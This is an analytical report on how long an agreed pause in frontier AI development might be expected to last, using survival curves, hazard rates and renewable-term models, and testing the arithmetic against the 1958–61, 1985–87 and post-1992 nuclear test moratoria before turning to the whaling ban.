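# How long an AI pause can be expected to last, and how much delay a longer one buys

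## The basic model: a pause that may collapse before its end date

A pause in AI development is a halt, or a sharp limit, on work toward AI systems more capable than today's best. Most people who want a pause want it to give safety research more time. The basic argument, as given in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), is that learning to build each new level of AI safely takes time, and that the amount of time matters even if AI systems do most of the research. People have long disagreed about whether a pause would be wise on balance. How long an agreed pause would last is a narrower question, and a good part of it can be answered with arithmetic.

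Proposals range from a delay of weeks to a permanent ban. In late November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would put off the main training run of its next model by six weeks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, halt frontier development in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

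These are all intended lengths. A party to a pause can withdraw, cheat or lose interest long before the end date, and then the date no longer matters. If a ten-year pause has a substantial chance of collapsing each year, it will last well under ten years on average. Beyond some point, setting a later end date adds almost nothing to the pause's expected length. That point depends on the chance of collapse and on whether that chance grows or shrinks as the pause continues.

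The phrase "a ten-year pause" is ambiguous, so this report uses four separate terms. The *nominal length*, L, is the duration that the parties agree on or that campaigners demand. *Collapse* means an unplanned end through breach, withdrawal or abandonment, so a pause that runs out on its agreed date has not collapsed. The *held time* is how long the pause stays in force, which is the nominal length or the time to collapse, whichever is shorter. The *effective delay* is how much later a given AI capability arrives than it would have without the pause.

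Suppose two governments agree to a ten-year pause and one of them walks out after four years. The nominal length is ten years and the held time is four. The effective delay is probably less than four, because chip factories keep running during a pause and developers restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a lab that waits a year can then retrace its old research path with an eighth of its computing power, instead of the half it would otherwise have needed. If it uses more than an eighth, it makes up some of the lost time. The delay can be much shorter than the held time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's modelling of Anthropic's six-week pause, which puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days if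 other research continues.

Held time is where the risk of collapse comes in, and the mathematics starts there.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

Maritime and life insurers used the tools for this in the nineteenth century to set profitable rates, according to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency. Engineers now apply them to machine parts, and medical researchers apply them to patients. The mathematics is the same whether the thing that fails is a fuel pump or a treaty, though the quality of the data differs a good deal.

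The *survival curve*, S(t), is the probability that a pause is still in force at time t. If a hundred identical pauses began on the same day, S(3) would be the share still in force three years later. The curve starts at 1 and can only fall or stay level.

The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that a pause still in force at time t collapses then. Suppose 40 of the hundred pauses collapse in the first year and 30 in the second. Fewer collapse in the second year, but the risk rises from 40% to 50%, because only 60 pauses were still in force when that year began.

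NIST compares the hazard rate to a car's speedometer, which shows the speed at one instant. A driver going 45 miles an hour may brake before covering a mile. A hazard rate of 0.2 a year is likewise slightly different from a 20% chance of collapse within the year. If the rate stays at 0.2 for twelve months, the chance of collapse is 18.1%, because the pool of surviving pauses shrinks over that time. Unlike a probability, a hazard rate can exceed 1. If a rate of 2 a year persisted, the average pause would last six months.

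The two quantities carry the same information. The hazard is the speed at which the survival curve falls, divided by its height:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

If H(t) is the hazard added up from the start of the pause to time t, then S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

If a pause can fail in several independent ways, their hazard rates add. NIST's rule for a machine whose independent parts all have to work is to multiply the parts' survival curves, which is equivalent to adding their hazard rates. If each of two governments has a hazard of 0.1 a year of abandoning a pause, and either exit would end it, the pause has a hazard of 0.2 a year. Independence is a strong assumption for governments. If a single crisis over Taiwan would drive both of them out on the same day, adding their hazards counts that crisis twice, and the true figure is lower.

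The method simplifies by treating a pause as either in force or over, whereas a real one may cover only some developers or gradually lose compliance while it formally stands. It also treats collapse as final. NIST uses hazard rates only for the first failure of things that nobody repairs, so a pause that governments renew or revive needs a different method.

"Hazard" here always means the chance that the pause collapses, whereas both of Gan's papers use the word for the chance per month of a catastrophe, such as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

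### Expected held time

Let T be the time at which a pause would collapse if it had no end date. The held time is then the smaller of T and L, and we want its average, E(L).

To find it, cut the pause into days. Each day adds one day to the held time if the pause is still in force, and nothing if it isn't. The average contribution of any given day is therefore the probability that the pause has survived that far. Day 1,000 of a pause with a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 days is worth 0.6 of a day. Add up all the days from the start to the end date and the total is the area under the survival curve:

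E(L) = ∫₀ᴸ S(t) dt

Medical statisticians know this quantity well. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it for clinical trials, where it is a patient's life expectancy up to some horizon, such as five years after treatment began. A pause stops at its end date if it hasn't already collapsed, whereas the horizon in a trial is only the point at which the analyst stops counting, and patients can live past it.

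Moving the end date back by a day adds a thin strip of height S(L) to the right-hand edge of the area. An extra month therefore increases expected held time by one month multiplied by S(L), the chance that the pause reaches its original end date. For a longer extension, such as a full year, the exact multiplier is the average of S over that year, which is a little below S(L).

The S(L) rule holds whatever the shape of the survival curve. Because the curve never rises, each extra year of planned pause adds no more expected held time than the year before it. The open questions are how quickly these returns diminish and whether they are already negligible at the lengths people are arguing about.

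The rule assumes that moving the end date doesn't change the curve. But a government that would have complied with a five-year pause might start cheating in year two of a twenty-year one. If so, the longer pause lowers the curve from the beginning, and it increases the expected delay only if the strip added at the end is larger than the area lost earlier.

### A constant hazard and its ceiling

The simplest case is a hazard that never changes. The survival curve is then S(t) = e^(−ht), an exponential decline like that of a radioactive substance, and the area under it up to L is

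E(L) = (1 − e^(−hL)) / h

As L grows, e^(−hL) shrinks toward zero and expected held time approaches 1/h, which is its *ceiling*. Even a pause with no end date would last only 1/h on average.

This example assumes h = 0.2 a year, a value chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Nobody has measured the hazard rate of an AI pause. At this rate, the ceiling is five years, and the standard lengths come out as follows.

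| Nominal length | Chance of reaching the end date | Expected held time (years) | Expected held time as a share of nominal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82% | 0.91 | 91% |
| 2 years | 67% | 1.65 | 82% |
| 5 years | 37% | 3.16 | 63% |
| 10 years | 14% | 4.32 | 43% |
| 20 years | 2% | 4.91 | 25% |
| No end date | – | 5.00 | – |

Extending a one-year pause to two years adds 0.74 years of expected held time. Extending a ten-year pause to twenty adds only 0.59 years, although the extension is ten times as long. At the same hazard rate, a permanent ban would last on average only about five weeks longer than a twenty-year ban.

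A constant hazard is easier to picture through its *half-life*, the time at which the pause has an even chance of still being in force. The half-life is 0.693/h, or about three and a half years when h is 0.2. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same mathematics to the rate at which AI systems fail during long tasks, and the explanation there also applies to a pause. With a constant hazard, the half-life is the median *remaining* life from any starting point. A pause that has already lasted nine years has the same median time left, three and a half years, as one that began today. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and anyone who believes that agreements become more or less stable with age has reason to doubt that a pause would have it.

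Each half-life added to the pause's planned length closes half of the remaining gap between expected held time and its ceiling. Expected held time is 2.5 years after one half-life, 3.75 after two, and about 4.4 after three. Doubling the planned length squares the chance of reaching the end date, a rule of thumb that Ord also gives for success rates. The chance therefore drops from 37% at five years to 14% at ten and 2% at twenty. Negotiators who wanted a 90% chance that the pause would run its full course could plan for about a seventh of a half-life, which at h = 0.2 is just over six months. For an 80% chance, they could plan for about thirteen months.

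One workable threshold for when more length adds little is the point at which an extra year of planned pause adds less than a tenth of a year to its expected duration, so that S(L) is below 0.1. With a constant hazard, this happens once L exceeds 2.3/h (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). At h = 0.2 the threshold is 11.5 years, and a pause of that planned length reaches 90% of its ceiling. The threshold varies greatly with the hazard. It is 4.6 years at h = 0.5, which gives a pause an average life of two years, and 46 years at h = 0.05. Somebody who thinks an AI pause would be that durable has good reason to argue for one lasting decades.

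The one-tenth cutoff is arbitrary. A few expected weeks are worth having if negotiators can get a later end date without giving anything up. If every additional year requires a concession on inspections, it makes sense to stop much earlier. At h = 0.2, once the nominal length reaches about seven years, an extra year adds only a quarter of a year to the pause's expected length.

How long a pause lasts also varies widely around the average. For a ten-year pause with h = 0.2, the average is 4.3 years and the standard deviation, from Royston and Parmar's formula for restricted survival time, is 3.3 years. About 18% of such pauses would collapse in the first year, and about 14% would last all ten. If an official planned a 4.3-year research programme based on the average, the pause would end before the programme did slightly more often than not.

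### When the hazard rises or falls

Most people who think about AI agreements expect the risk of collapse to change from year to year, but they disagree about whether it will rise or fall.

The case for a rising hazard is that technology keeps improving during a pause. Gan points out that computing power grows even if everyone obeys, so a country that cheated in year four could need less time to reach the pre-pause frontier than one that cheated in year one. The other side would have less time to notice and respond, and deterring a breakout would take more monitoring. Carlsmith has a related worry that algorithmic advances will let any computing power outside the agreement do more. Inspectors can count chips, but algorithmic research is harder to monitor or prevent. Carlsmith thinks this could significantly limit how long restraint lasts, especially between countries that distrust each other.

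The hazard could also fall over time as agencies hire staff, companies adjust their plans, and politicians who opposed the pause move on to other causes. There is a purely statistical reason too. Ord notes that a mixture of things with different constant hazards has a falling hazard overall, because the fragile ones drop out first. The same reasoning applies to a single pause when we don't know how fragile it is.

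The standard way to allow for either possibility is the *Weibull curve*:

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ is a length of time that stretches or squeezes the curve, and k, the *shape parameter*, sets how the hazard changes with age. The hazard rate is (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), which rises as the pause ages if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. If k equals 1, age drops out of the formula and the hazard is constant. The Weibull is flexible and also has some theoretical justification. NIST describes it as the natural curve for systems that fail when the weakest of many competing links gives way, which fits an agreement with many ways to go wrong fairly well.

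The table below isolates the effect of shape by comparing three curves with the same ceiling of five years. The first column has a rising hazard (k = 2, λ = 5.64), the middle one a constant hazard of 0.2 (k = 1, λ = 5) and the last a falling hazard (k = 0.5, λ = 2.5). The parameters are again illustrative.

| Nominal length | Rising hazard, k = 2 | Constant hazard, k = 1 | Falling hazard, k = 0.5 |
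|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 2 years | 1.92 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| 5 years | 3.95 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| 10 years | 4.94 | 4.32 | 2.97 |
| 20 years | 5.00 | 4.91 | 3.87 |
| No end date | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Gain from 10 to 20 years | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

All entries are expected held time in years. Doubling a ten-year pause adds about three weeks under the rising hazard and almost eleven months under the falling one, roughly fifteen times as much, even though the two pauses have the same average life in the long run.

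With k = 2, the hazard is only 0.06 a year at the first anniversary but rises to 0.63 by the tenth. Nearly all of these pauses survive their early years, but almost none last through the second decade, so an end date that late has almost no pauses left to end. With k = 0.5, the hazard starts very high, is still 0.32 at the first anniversary, and falls to 0.10 by the tenth. Half of these pauses collapse within fifteen months. The five-year average depends on a small number that last for decades, which is possible only if the end date is late.

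A falling hazard makes length more valuable at the margin, but the pause with the falling hazard has the shortest expected held time at every finite length in the table. A five-year pause with a falling hazard lasts about two years on average, against nearly four with a rising hazard. The k = 0.5 pause must be about a century long to get as close to its ceiling as the k = 2 pause gets in ten years.

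The difference also doesn't show up at once. At ten years the constant and falling hazards happen to give the same chance of survival, 13.5%, so an eleventh year is worth nearly the same under both. By twenty years, 6% of the pauses with a falling hazard remain, compared with 2% of those with a constant one. Judged by the one-tenth threshold, extra length stops adding much after 8.6 years when k is 2, 11.5 when k is 1 and 13.3 when k is 0.5. This range is narrower than the bottom row of the table might suggest.

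Ord's work on AI agents shows how hard it is to tell which shape is right. The 2025 analysis assumed a constant hazard and found that it fitted the data reasonably well. In February 2026 Ord withdrew that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data and found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6. Another two-parameter curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and the two curves' estimates of the length of task that an AI could complete with 99% reliability differed by a factor of twenty. Curves that are close in the middle of the data can differ greatly at the ends. This is a problem for estimating the value of a longer pause, which is S(L) at a late date, at the far end of the curve. There are also very few comparable pauses to fit a curve to, whereas Ord and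 Hamilton had results on a large set of tasks.

The true curve may not be a Weibull. NIST reports that many machine parts have a bathtub-shaped hazard, which is high at first while defective units fail, then low and flat for a long time, then rising as parts wear out. A pause might well behave the same way, with a dangerous first year of testing and accusations, then a settled period, then growing strain as the technology advances. No single value of k can produce this shape, so the practical approach is to assume a separate constant hazard for each period and join the pieces. The S(L) rule works on the result as it does on any other survival curve.

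### Making a pause longer or making it stronger

The area under a survival curve grows with a later end date, which extends the curve to the right, or a lower hazard rate, which raises it. When the hazard rate falls, the gain is the area between the old curve and the new one. Royston and Parmar measure the benefit of a medical treatment in the same way.

Negotiators usually have limited leverage, so it matters which of the two has the larger effect. The comparison below assumes a constant hazard of 0.2 and gives expected held time in years.

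| Nominal length | As agreed | Double the length | Halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91 | 1.65 | 0.95 |
| 5 years | 3.16 | 4.32 | 3.93 |
| 10 years | 4.32 | 4.91 | 6.32 |
| 20 years | 4.91 | 5.00 | 8.65 |

For a ten-year pause, halving the hazard adds two years of expected held time, while doubling the length adds seven months. For a one-year pause, doubling the length adds far more than halving the hazard, because so short a pause loses little time to collapse. Its expected held time is already 0.91 years, so even a perfect guarantee against collapse could add only about five weeks. A twenty-year pause is limited almost entirely by the hazard rate, since few such pauses would last to their end date. Making it longer cannot raise its expected held time above five years, but halving the hazard raises that ceiling to ten.

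To choose between doubling the length and halving the hazard, the parties need only judge whether the pause has a better than 30% chance of reaching its end date. If they think it does, doubling the length adds more expected time. If they think its chpances are worse, halving the hazard adds more. The switch comes when hL is about 1.22, which is a nominal length of 6.1 years when h is 0.2. For small percentage changes in length or hazard, it comes at nearly the same place, 6.3 years.

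The rule assumes a constant hazard rate. It also treats doubling the planned length of a pause and halving the hazard rate as equally difficult, which there is no reason to expect. Changing "five years" to "ten years" in a draft takes a moment, however difficult it is politically. Halving the hazard rate may require inspectors in data centres, a way of settling disputes, or a change in what each side believes about the other.

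The model combines the effects of elections, intelligence reports, corporate lobbying, technical surprises and mutual suspicion into a single hazard rate, such as 0.2. That number doesn't show which cause dominates or which one a negotiator could do something about. Two pauses can have the same hazard rate for unrelated reasons, one because a new president might withdraw from it and the other because a rival might build a hidden data centre, and the measures that would strengthen the first could be useless for the second. The model can show that durability is worth more than length in a given case, but finding out how to make a pause more durable requires an understanding of the politics and the technology.

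### Expected delay and the value of delay

The formula for E(L) counts every year of a pause equally, but a year's value depends on what people do with it. Gan stresses that extra time for safety research has value only if the research turns it into protection, and that nobody knows how fast it does. In principle, we can easily adjust the formula by weighting time by v(t), the value per year of a pause that still holds at age t. The expected value of the whole pause is then the area under v(t) × S(t), and one more year at the end adds v(L) × S(L) instead of S(L). Long pauses are worth even less than the tables suggest if the best safety ideas come early and later years yield little, but more if the later years are the productive ones.

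In the extreme case, a pause has no value unless it lasts until the safety work is finished. In one of Gan's scenarios, which uses inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, the danger from the final AI model is 57 times what regulators would permit. Safety research has to halve that danger nearly six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to it. If a pause had to supply all of that time, a one-year pause would be too short even if everyone kept to it. A two-year pause with a hazard of 0.2 would have a 75% chance of lasting long enough, and making it longer would not improve those odds.

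Lifland thinks the requirement is much bigger, and that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If the requirement is eight years, a figure chosen only for illustration, and h = 0.2, a five-year pause is expected to hold for more than three years but has no chance of meeting the requirement. A ten-year pause has a 20% chance. Extending it to twenty years doesn't change that chance, but halving the hazard raises it to 45%.

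A pause can also do harm while it holds. Carlsmith favours trying hard to make restraint possible, but worries that international restraint could concentrate power, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or provoke a backlash without improving safety. In any year when these harms outweigh the protection gained, v(t) is negative, and the expected harm from that year rises with the chance that the pause lasts through it.

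## Nuclear test moratoria: 1958–61, 1985–87 and since 1992

This arithmetic can be tried on past pauses in nuclear testing. Several governments have stopped nuclear tests for a stated period while keeping their weapons and laboratories, and the dates on which they stopped and restarted are public. Each of the three pauses below lasted longer than the term governments first set for it. Held time in the table includes extensions.

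| Pause | First term | Held time | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and Soviet Union, from 31 October 1958 | 12 months | 34 months | The Soviet Union resumed, 20 months after the last US end date |
| Soviet Union alone, from 6 August 1985 | 5 months | 17 months | Moscow let it expire and tested eight weeks later |
| US, from autumn 1992 | 9 months | 34 years so far | Still in force |

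### The three-power halt of 1958–61

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that an international system could police a ban on nuclear tests. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower then offered to stop US tests for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Under the treaty, the United States would renew the halt one year at a time, provided that the inspection system was working and wider arms control was making satisfactory progress.

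The pause nearly failed in its first week. The United States and Britain stopped testing on 31 October 1958, although the Americans had not finished a test series, but the Soviet Union continued. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing. He kept to the suspension anyway "for the time being", and the Soviet Union then stopped testing.

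The following summer, Eisenhower moved the end date from 31 October to 31 December 1959. Time magazine explained that the Geneva talks were in recess until mid-October, and that the earlier date would have left too little time for progress after his meeting with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Britain extended its halt to match. The Soviet government announced that it would not test until another country did.

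By December there was still no treaty. The physicist Harold Brown cabled the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should resume testing, according to the summary in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted to keep the halt going without promising anything. He advised officials to think privately of continuing it "on a week-to-week basis", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. On 29 December Eisenhower said that the moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States would then be free to resume testing, but would announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959).

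For the next 20 months, the United States was under no obligation to maintain the halt and had set no end date for it, yet none of the three powers tested. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded four nuclear devices in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. The Soviet Union had pledged not to resume testing until another country tested, and the French tests arguably met that condition.

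The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded a device over Semipalatinsk. The White House judged the device substantially larger than the Hiroshima bomb, according to Realtime1960s' *Soviets resume testing of nuclear weapons*. A nuclear test takes more than two days to prepare, so the work must have begun during the moratorium. The series that followed was the largest ever by explosive yield, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Testing on that scale probably made up some of the lost time, which would make the effective delay shorter than the 34 months the moratorium lasted.

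### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union began a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing, initially until the end of that year, and invited the United States to join. Moscow extended it four times (The Press, *Soviets to resume N-testing*, 1987), but the Reagan administration refused and kept testing.

In August 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing until 1 January 1987. Analysts at the FBIS (1986), the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in the West. But he also took unusual trouble to justify the extension to the Soviet public, and the analysts suggested that he might be under pressure to resume testing.

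By December 1986 the Soviet leadership was preparing to end the moratorium. In *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, Zaykov, Sokolov, Dobrynin and colleagues (1986) told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the United States had carried out 23 tests during the halt, and that continuing it might harm Soviet security. They also wanted to keep the goodwill the halt had earned. They therefore proposed to let it expire on schedule, resume testing only after the first US test of 1987, and test no more often than before.

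The United States tested in early February 1987. Gorbachev said he was no longer bound by the moratorium, and Soviet officials told American scientists monitoring the main test site to switch off their instruments. The Soviet Union tested on 26 February.

The 1985–87 pause reached its end date and the Soviet government chose not to renew it, which does not count as a collapse under the definition used here. The 1958 halt did collapse, because the Soviet Union withdrew from an open-ended pledge. A model of renewable pauses therefore needs separate probabilities for collapse and non-renewal.

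### The US halt since 1992

The third pause began as an amendment to a spending bill. According to *Nuclear Testing Ban*, by the environmental group League of Conservation Voters, the amendment required the United States to stop testing for nine months. Over the next three and a quarter years, the country could carry out up to 15 tests to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. Testing would end after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested.

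Congress therefore expected testing to restart in mid-1993, and the Clinton administration planned nine explosions. Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993) reported that the administration hoped to appease members of Congress who opposed indefinite testing, but that the plans only strengthened opposition to any testing. On 3 July, in *The President's Radio Address* (1993), Clinton extended the halt to at least September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests". He argued that more tests would bring some improvements in safety but would also lead other countries to resume testing.

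Three months later China tested a nuclear weapon. Clinton ordered the Energy Department to prepare to test in 1994 but put off deciding whether to do so, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993). In March 1994 he extended the halt again, through September 1995. The White House gave three reasons in a statement that Ledogar forwarded to the UN's disarmament conference (*Letter dated 16 March 1994 from the Representative of the United States*, 1994): the other nuclear powers had not responded to China's test with their own, talks on a treaty were going well, and a US test could hurt the effort to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

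In August 1995 Clinton committed the United States to seeking a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1995) also called for yearly checks on the arsenal and reserved the right to test if the weapons failed them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By its thirtieth anniversary 188 countries had signed it, but it has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it and some have refused. The US Senate voted it down in 1999 and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

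American law no longer requires the country to maintain its halt to nuclear testing. Under the U.S. Code's *Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, the ban on underground tests after September 1996 lifts once any foreign state tests. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The United States has continued the halt as a matter of policy.

That policy came into doubt in October 2025, when President Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The instruction was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast, that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads. Some people thought the president meant missiles, and later statements by the vice president and defence secretary didn't clarify what he meant.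 Energy Secretary Chris Wright quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear explosions. Eleven months later there had been none, and Trump had not repeated the claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The dispute moved on to whether others were cheating. In 2026 the United States accused China of a low-yield test in June 2020. Russia faces similar accusations, and both China and Russia deny testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the United States was pressing China for mutual inspections.

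Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), wrote on 9 October that no state was openly violating the treaty, that the seismic data on the alleged Chinese test were inconclusive, and that the worldwide halt faced "unprecedented new challenges". If the accusation is true, compliance with the global pause has eroded somewhat since 2020, although the pause formally remains in place. The United States has continued to comply with its own pause.

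### Constant or rising hazard

The 1985–87 halt looks most like a pause with a rising hazard, meaning one that becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. Each US test added to what the Soviet military thought it was losing, and the December 1986 proposal was based on the running total. Any pause that one side observes alone while its rival keeps working is likely to follow the same pattern.

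The evidence from 1958–61 is mixed on whether the risk of a moratorium ending grows over time. The US commitment shrank from a year to two months and then to nothing, while the talks stalled and France tested, which suggests that the risk grew. But the Soviet tests of early November 1958 gave Eisenhower an excuse to quit in the first week, so the risk may have been as high then as at any later time.

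One ending provides very little information about a hazard rate, let alone about how that rate changes as a pause ages. If the hazard of the 1958 halt was constant, its collapse after 2.8 years gives a best estimate of 0.35 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.009 to 1.3. That is an average life of anywhere between nine months and more than a century. Letting the hazard change with age makes the estimate even less useful, because the Weibull curve that best fits a single observation puts all the risk on the day the pause collapsed.

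The halt that began in 1992 has not ended, but its length is some evidence that its hazard, or risk of ending, has been low. At a constant hazard of 0.2 a year, a pause would have about a one in a thousand chance of lasting 34 years. Even at 0.088 a year, the chance would be only 5%. The risk also does not seem to have risen steadily. The halt was most in doubt in 1993, when its first term ran out and China tested, and again in 2025, with a long and mostly quiet stretch between. This pattern is closer to the "bathtub curve" that engineers see in machine parts, where the risk of failure is high early, then falls, and rises again late.

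Choosing this pause because it lasted would bias the estimate. The Soviet record provides a partial check because the Nuclear Weapon Archive lists five Soviet moratoria, including the failures. Four ended within three years. The fifth followed the last Soviet test in October 1990, and Russia has kept it for 36 years, leaving aside disputed accusations of violations. A single constant hazard rate fits this record badly, because at the best estimate of about 0.09 a year, only 3% of pauses would last as long as the fifth has. A mixture of fragile and durable pauses fits better, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from five cases in one country, and at least one of those pauses also gave the Soviets time to prepare for underground testing.

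There are two reasons to expect the current halt to be more durable than most. First, the United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear explosions, so a freeze preserves its lead in data. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) said that if Washington resumed testing, other countries would too, and would get a chance to catch up. Second, laboratories can keep studying and maintaining warheads without nuclear explosions. A pause on AI development would be more demanding because it would restrict the research itself, and a leading developer might see little benefit in freezing its lead if it thought that more progress would widen it. The halt's 34 years are therefore weak evidence about how long an AI pause would last.

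### Expected held time when a pause can be renewed

The formula for E(L) assumes that a pause cannot outlast its scheduled end date. The 1992 halt had a first term of nine months, so the formula would have given an expected duration of less than that, whatever the hazard rate. The halt has so far lasted about 45 times as long as its first term. If the parties can renew a pause, its nominal length determines only when they must next decide whether to continue.

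Suppose a pause is divided into renewable terms of T years each, where T now means the length of a term, not the time of collapse. Within a term, the pause faces a constant hazard h of collapse. If it reaches the end of a term, the parties renew it with probability r. Let V be the expected total time the pause holds across all terms.

The first term contributes E(T), the expected held time of a single pause of that length. The pause reaches the end of the term with probability e^(−hT), so a second term begins with probability r·e^(−hT). Because the hazard and the chance of renewal never change, a pause starting its second term has the same prospects as one starting its first, and its expected remaining time is again V. This gives

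V = E(T) + r·e^(−hT)·V

and therefore

V = E(T) / (1 − r·e^(−hT))

This example assumes, for illustration, one-year terms, a hazard of 0.1 a year and a 90% chance of renewal. Each term holds for 0.95 years on average, and the chance of reaching a second term is 81%, so the series lasts 5.1 years on average. At the same hazard, a single five-year term with no renewal would last 3.9 years on average, and a single ten-year term 6.3. The series of one-year terms therefore has the same expected duration as a fixed term of about seven years.

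The result is sensitive to r, as the next table shows for the same hazard of 0.1. Entries are expected held time in years.

| Length of each term | Never renewed | 80% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance | Always renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 5 years | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 10 |

If the parties always renew, the pause's expected length reaches the ceiling of 1/h, the same as for an open-ended pause, whatever the length of the term. Otherwise, for the same chance of renewal, shorter terms lead to a shorter expected pause because it has to be renewed more often. One-year terms give a longer expected pause than a single five-year term only if r is above 84%, and than a single ten-year term only if r is above 94%.

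### Whether short renewable terms are a good idea

The argument against short terms is that a pause can lapse at every expiry date. In the model, a 10% chance of lapsing each year has nearly the same effect as adding 0.105 to the hazard rate, so annual expiry dates roughly double a hazard rate of 0.1.

Politicians seem to organise around these dates. Time's *The atom nuclear test debate* reports that the 1958 halt drew almost no public debate for its first twelve months. Then, almost on the anniversary, New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, went on television to urge that testing resume. The approaching first end date in 1993 led to the plan for nine tests. In June 1996, three months before the law's last deadline, senators proposed an amendment to replace it (Congressional Record, 1996). A White House official warned, in a letter also printed in the Congressional Record, that the change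 risked derailing the treaty talks when they were close to success.

But most of the end dates passed without a test. By a rough count, the three pauses reached an end date ten times: twice in 1959, five times under Gorbachev, and once each in 1993, 1994 and 1995. Testing resumed only after the January 1987 expiry. In December 1959 Eisenhower declined to renew the pause, but it continued anyway. The nine-in-ten ratio matches the 90% in the example by coincidence. It is not a measurement of r, because the terms ranged from about two months to fifteen, and a president deciding whether to extend a halt in 1994 faced different circumstances from Gorbachev in 1986.

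The best argument for short terms is that governments will agree to them. Eisenhower offered one year while the two sides still had no inspection system, and Congress started with nine months. With the numbers above, one-year terms give a longer expected pause than a fixed ten-year term if the ten-year agreement is less than about four-fifths as likely to be signed. Its chances could easily be that low when the negotiators distrust each other.

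A short term may also reduce the risk of collapse before it ends. A government that can leave lawfully in a few months has less reason to cheat or quit now, and the Soviet officials of 1986 did wait for their end date. If one-year terms halved the hazard within each term to 0.05, the series would last 6.8 years on average, longer than the ten-year pause would at the original hazard. But a reluctant party may just be waiting for the term to end so it can refuse to renew, in which case a lower hazard (h) comes with a lower chance of renewal (r). We can't separate the two effects using these three cases.

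At h = 0.1 and r = 0.9, a series of one-year terms has an expected held time more than a year longer than that of a fixed five-year term, but it is less likely to last five full years. It has a 40% chance of doing so, because it must avoid collapse throughout and be renewed four times, while the fixed term has a 61% chance. The fixed term is therefore better for a safety programme that is worth something only if it gets all five years.

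How long a pause lasts depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. When the end dates in 1959 and 1987 passed, governments were free to test unless they had made new commitments. The 1992 law instead kept the ban in place after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested. Opponents of the pause then had to win a decision to restart testing, whereas before they had needed only to block an extension. An AI agreement could likewise continue from year to year unless a party gave notice. This would keep the lawful exit and the regular review while bringing r closer to 1, but a government would lose some of the leverage it could have used at each renewal to get better inspections.

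## The whaling moratorium, and the argument that bans harden with age

The international ban on commercial whaling stays in force unless governments vote to change it. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose member governments set catch limits under a 1946 treaty, adopted the ban in 1982 by setting every commercial limit at zero. *The 'moratorium'*, a page from the IWC's old website, calls the decision a pause and gives two main reasons for it. The science was too uncertain for members to agree on catch limits, and they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. More research could settle only the first problem.

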